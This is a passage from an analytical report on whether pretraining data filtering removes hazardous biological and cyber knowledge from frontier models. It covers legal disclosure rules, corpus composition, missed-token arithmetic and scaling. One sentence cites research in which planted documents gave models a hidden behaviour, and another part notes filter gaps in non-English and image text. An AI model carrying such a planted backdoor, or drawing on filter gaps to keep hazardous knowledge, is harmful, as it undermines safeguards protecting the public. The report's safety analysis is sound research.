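The complaint therefore still largely holds. Chen and colleagues answer it best, but they describe an experiment and don't say whether Anthropic uses the filter on the models it sells.

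Developers of biological models have been more open about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2 and ESM3-open, models trained on DNA and protein sequences, whose developers stated what they had excluded. Stating exclusions is easier for sequences because public databases already label them by organism.

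Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since a list of deleted documents would show an attacker what to read. But they could publish the share of text they removed, the filter's recall on real documents and the change in test scores without helping anyone build a weapon.

### What the law makes visible

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They fill in a template from the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026.

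OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in Europe. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 and is dated 23 July. Each is about seven pages long.

Developers report the amount of data only in broad bands. Both companies chose the highest band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, so the figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. Both also reported more than a billion images, and OpenAI reported more than a million hours each of audio and video.

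Under the template, developers should list the top 10% of crawled web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead described kinds of sites, such as technical repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. An auditor with a list of domains could download a sample of pages from each and estimate how much hazardous material they contain, but can't do this with the companies' descriptions.

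The template's only requirement on filtering is a general description of how the developer removes illegal content. Illegal content includes child abuse images, but most text on hazardous biology is legal, including the scientific papers that O'Brien and colleagues' filter targeted. A developer could mention a biology filter in an optional field for other information about data processing, but both companies left that field empty.

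California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since 2022 and offer to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, covering the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. They must also describe any cleaning or processing and its purpose. This comes closer than the European rule to what safety researchers need, but developers still don't have to report how much data they removed or how well any filtering worked.

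Auditors can make some use of these documents:

- The summaries give the latest date of data collection, which is 6 August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Test questions written after that date cannot have been in the original training data, so they are suitable for the twin benchmarks and comparison texts used to detect contamination. OpenAI's summary also covers later releases of the model, however, and those could include newer data.
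- Both companies name Common Crawl as a source. Auditors can search it for a kind of content, though they can't tell which pages survived the filters.
- OpenAI names three of the models that wrote its synthetic data, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Outsiders can test what those models know about a dangerous subject, and therefore what they could have passed on.

Evaluators would need considerably more information to judge a filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of information developers could give outside evaluators. The minimal level includes the topics and sources the developer excluded and the dual-use topics it kept. The comprehensive level adds the proportions of each kind of data and the filtering criteria. Neither European summary reaches the minimal level, because neither names a dual-use topic. Reflection's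 report includes some of the comprehensive information, such as proportions and quality criteria, but it does not list dual-use topics either.

### How frontier corpora differ from open ones

Beam is the best available guide to what a large modern corpus looks like, although closed companies may build theirs differently. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as a *Deep Ignorance* model. By the usual formula, counting only active parameters, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly 150 times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* run and about a 150th of the estimate for Grok 4.

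Its corpus is also much more technical than ordinary web text. Code makes up 35% of the training tokens, and scientific and mathematical text another 24%. Reflection found that the standard rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its selected technical web pages. Many open corpora start with such rules, so they may contain much less technical writing than a frontier corpus. If so, a biology filter tested on them would have had less relevant text to remove.

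Large developers repeat their best text. Beam's corpus has 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and the model trained on the scientific portion 2.1 times on average. If a hazardous paper gets past the safety filter and the quality classifier rates it highly, the model will probably train on it more than once. A small experiment could imitate this repetition the way Reflection did for its own test models. It reduced the amount of available text in proportion to the length of training, so that each source repeated as often as it would in the full run.

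Larger runs also use more of the lower-quality pages. Reflection sorted its English web text into 20 quality levels and found that the smallest test models did best with the top three, while the largest did best with the top six. It kept nine levels for Beam itself. Mohri and colleagues also found that large models benefit from text that small ones are better off without. A safety classifier may not have been tested on such pages.

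Text in languages other than English is harder to filter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the internet's many languages among the reasons filtering is difficult, alongside cost, classifier errors and damage to dataset quality. Non-English web pages made up only 5% of Beam's training text, but that is 1.2 trillion tokens, more than twice the whole *Deep Ignorance* corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list came from English-language papers and would miss most equivalent terms in Russian or Chinese.

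Images create a similar gap, because a text filter cannot screen the words in a labelled diagram or a photographed page unless the developer extracts them first. OpenAI includes diagrams and images containing text in its training data, but O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford trained their models only on text.

Synthetic text can reintroduce what a filter removed. If OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 to generate training examples for its successor, some of what GPT-5.6 learned about a filtered subject may pass to the new model unless OpenAI filters those examples too. Labelling also becomes harder at the frontier. Rathi and Radford point out that they labelled data with models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer training the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

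Post-training adds material after the pretraining data has been filtered. OpenAI, for example, hired experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work. Reflection's largest stage of reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks, while the *Deep Ignorance* models had no reinforcement learning.

The effect of post-training can also depend on model size. When Reflection increased the size of one safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7% and the score for handling harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A safety result from a small filtered model could also change with model size, even if the filter worked equally well at both sizes.

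A finished frontier model usually has search tools, so it can look up facts that a filter removed from its training data. A larger model would probably make better use of what it finds.

Some dangerous skills may not depend on any identifiable set of documents. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's cyber skill probably comes from general ability rather than targeted training. If so, deleting texts about hacking from the training data would not remove much of that skill, because the model would still learn to program and to reason about software.

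### The arithmetic of missed documents

No filter catches everything, and the same error rate leaves more text behind in a larger corpus:

missed tokens = corpus size × share on the target subject × (1 − recall)

Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus is about the target subject and that a filter catches 95% of that material. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published them for a frontier corpus. In 550 billion tokens, the size of the *Deep Ignorance* training set, the filter would miss 27.5 million tokens. In 20 trillion tokens, it would miss 1 billion. To miss only 27.5 million in the larger corpus, the filter would have to catch 99.86% of the material.

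A filter that works poorly on a small part of the corpus can miss much more target text overall. If 5% of the 20 trillion tokens are in languages where the filter catches only half of the target text, the total missed rises from 1 billion to 1.45 billion tokens, with about a third of those tokens in these languages.

The text that the filter misses makes up the same share of both corpora, 0.005%. The larger corpus is more dangerous only if a model's knowledge of a subject depends on the number of tokens about it in the training data, rather than their share. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

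Some evidence suggests that the number of examples in the training data matters. In experiments, nearly the same number of planted documents was enough to give models of different sizes the same hidden behaviour. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through those pages.

*DETER* (2026), a study of medical filtering in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, found that the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly 0.0005% of its pretraining data, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Text that a filter misses probably has less effect per token, because it is scattered through pretraining rather than concentrated at the end. If 5% of a 20-billion-token corpus is medical and a filter misses 1% of that, 10 million medical tokens remain. A filtered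 model could therefore have seen many times 100,000 medical tokens in pretraining and still benefit from a short period of training on medical text at the end.

### Why filtering became more effective with scale

Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict the worry about missed text, because their filter's effect grew with model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, their smallest model trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and their largest on 36 billion, so the amount of missed medical text would have grown about 30-fold, close to the 36-fold increase in the example above.

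Part of the disagreement is about what "more effective" means. The compute slowdown is measured against an unfiltered model, so a larger filtered model can have a greater slowdown than a smaller one and still know more. In the earlier example, where filtering halved the scaling exponent, 100 times the compute made the slowdown ten times larger. If the exponents are 0.05 and 0.025, the unfiltered model's loss falls by 21% over that range, and the filtered model's loss still falls by 11%. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon cares about its actual ability, not how it compares with a hypothetical unfiltered version.

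The other main assumption concerns the length of training. Rathi and Radford kept tokens per parameter constant, so the amount of text the filter missed also stayed constant per parameter. Frontier developers often train for much longer, which gives a model more opportunities to learn from whatever the filter missed. Beam, for example, was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, or 47 per total parameter. In the study of protein models, however, the researchers expect that longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. They trained their models for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. They did not test this expectation, and protein sequences may be easier to filter cleanly than web text.

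A filter's effect also depends on which documents it misses. Rathi and Radford's filters and test texts were all in English, and their models took no image input. At the frontier, the missed documents are more likely to be concentrated in whole categories, such as scanned papers or text in one foreign language. A complete laboratory manual in Russian could teach a model more than the same number of medical words scattered through unrelated English pages.

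A fairly small experiment could separate the effect of the number of missed tokens from the effect of their share of the training data. Researchers would train one 1.8-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens of filtered text and another on 360 billion, adding the same medical documents to both. Each would need a matching model trained without those documents, to measure how much they raised its medical scores. Equal gains would mean that the number of missed tokens matters, while a smaller gain in the longer run would point to their share. Training all four models would cost about $16,000 at the H100 rental price used earlier.
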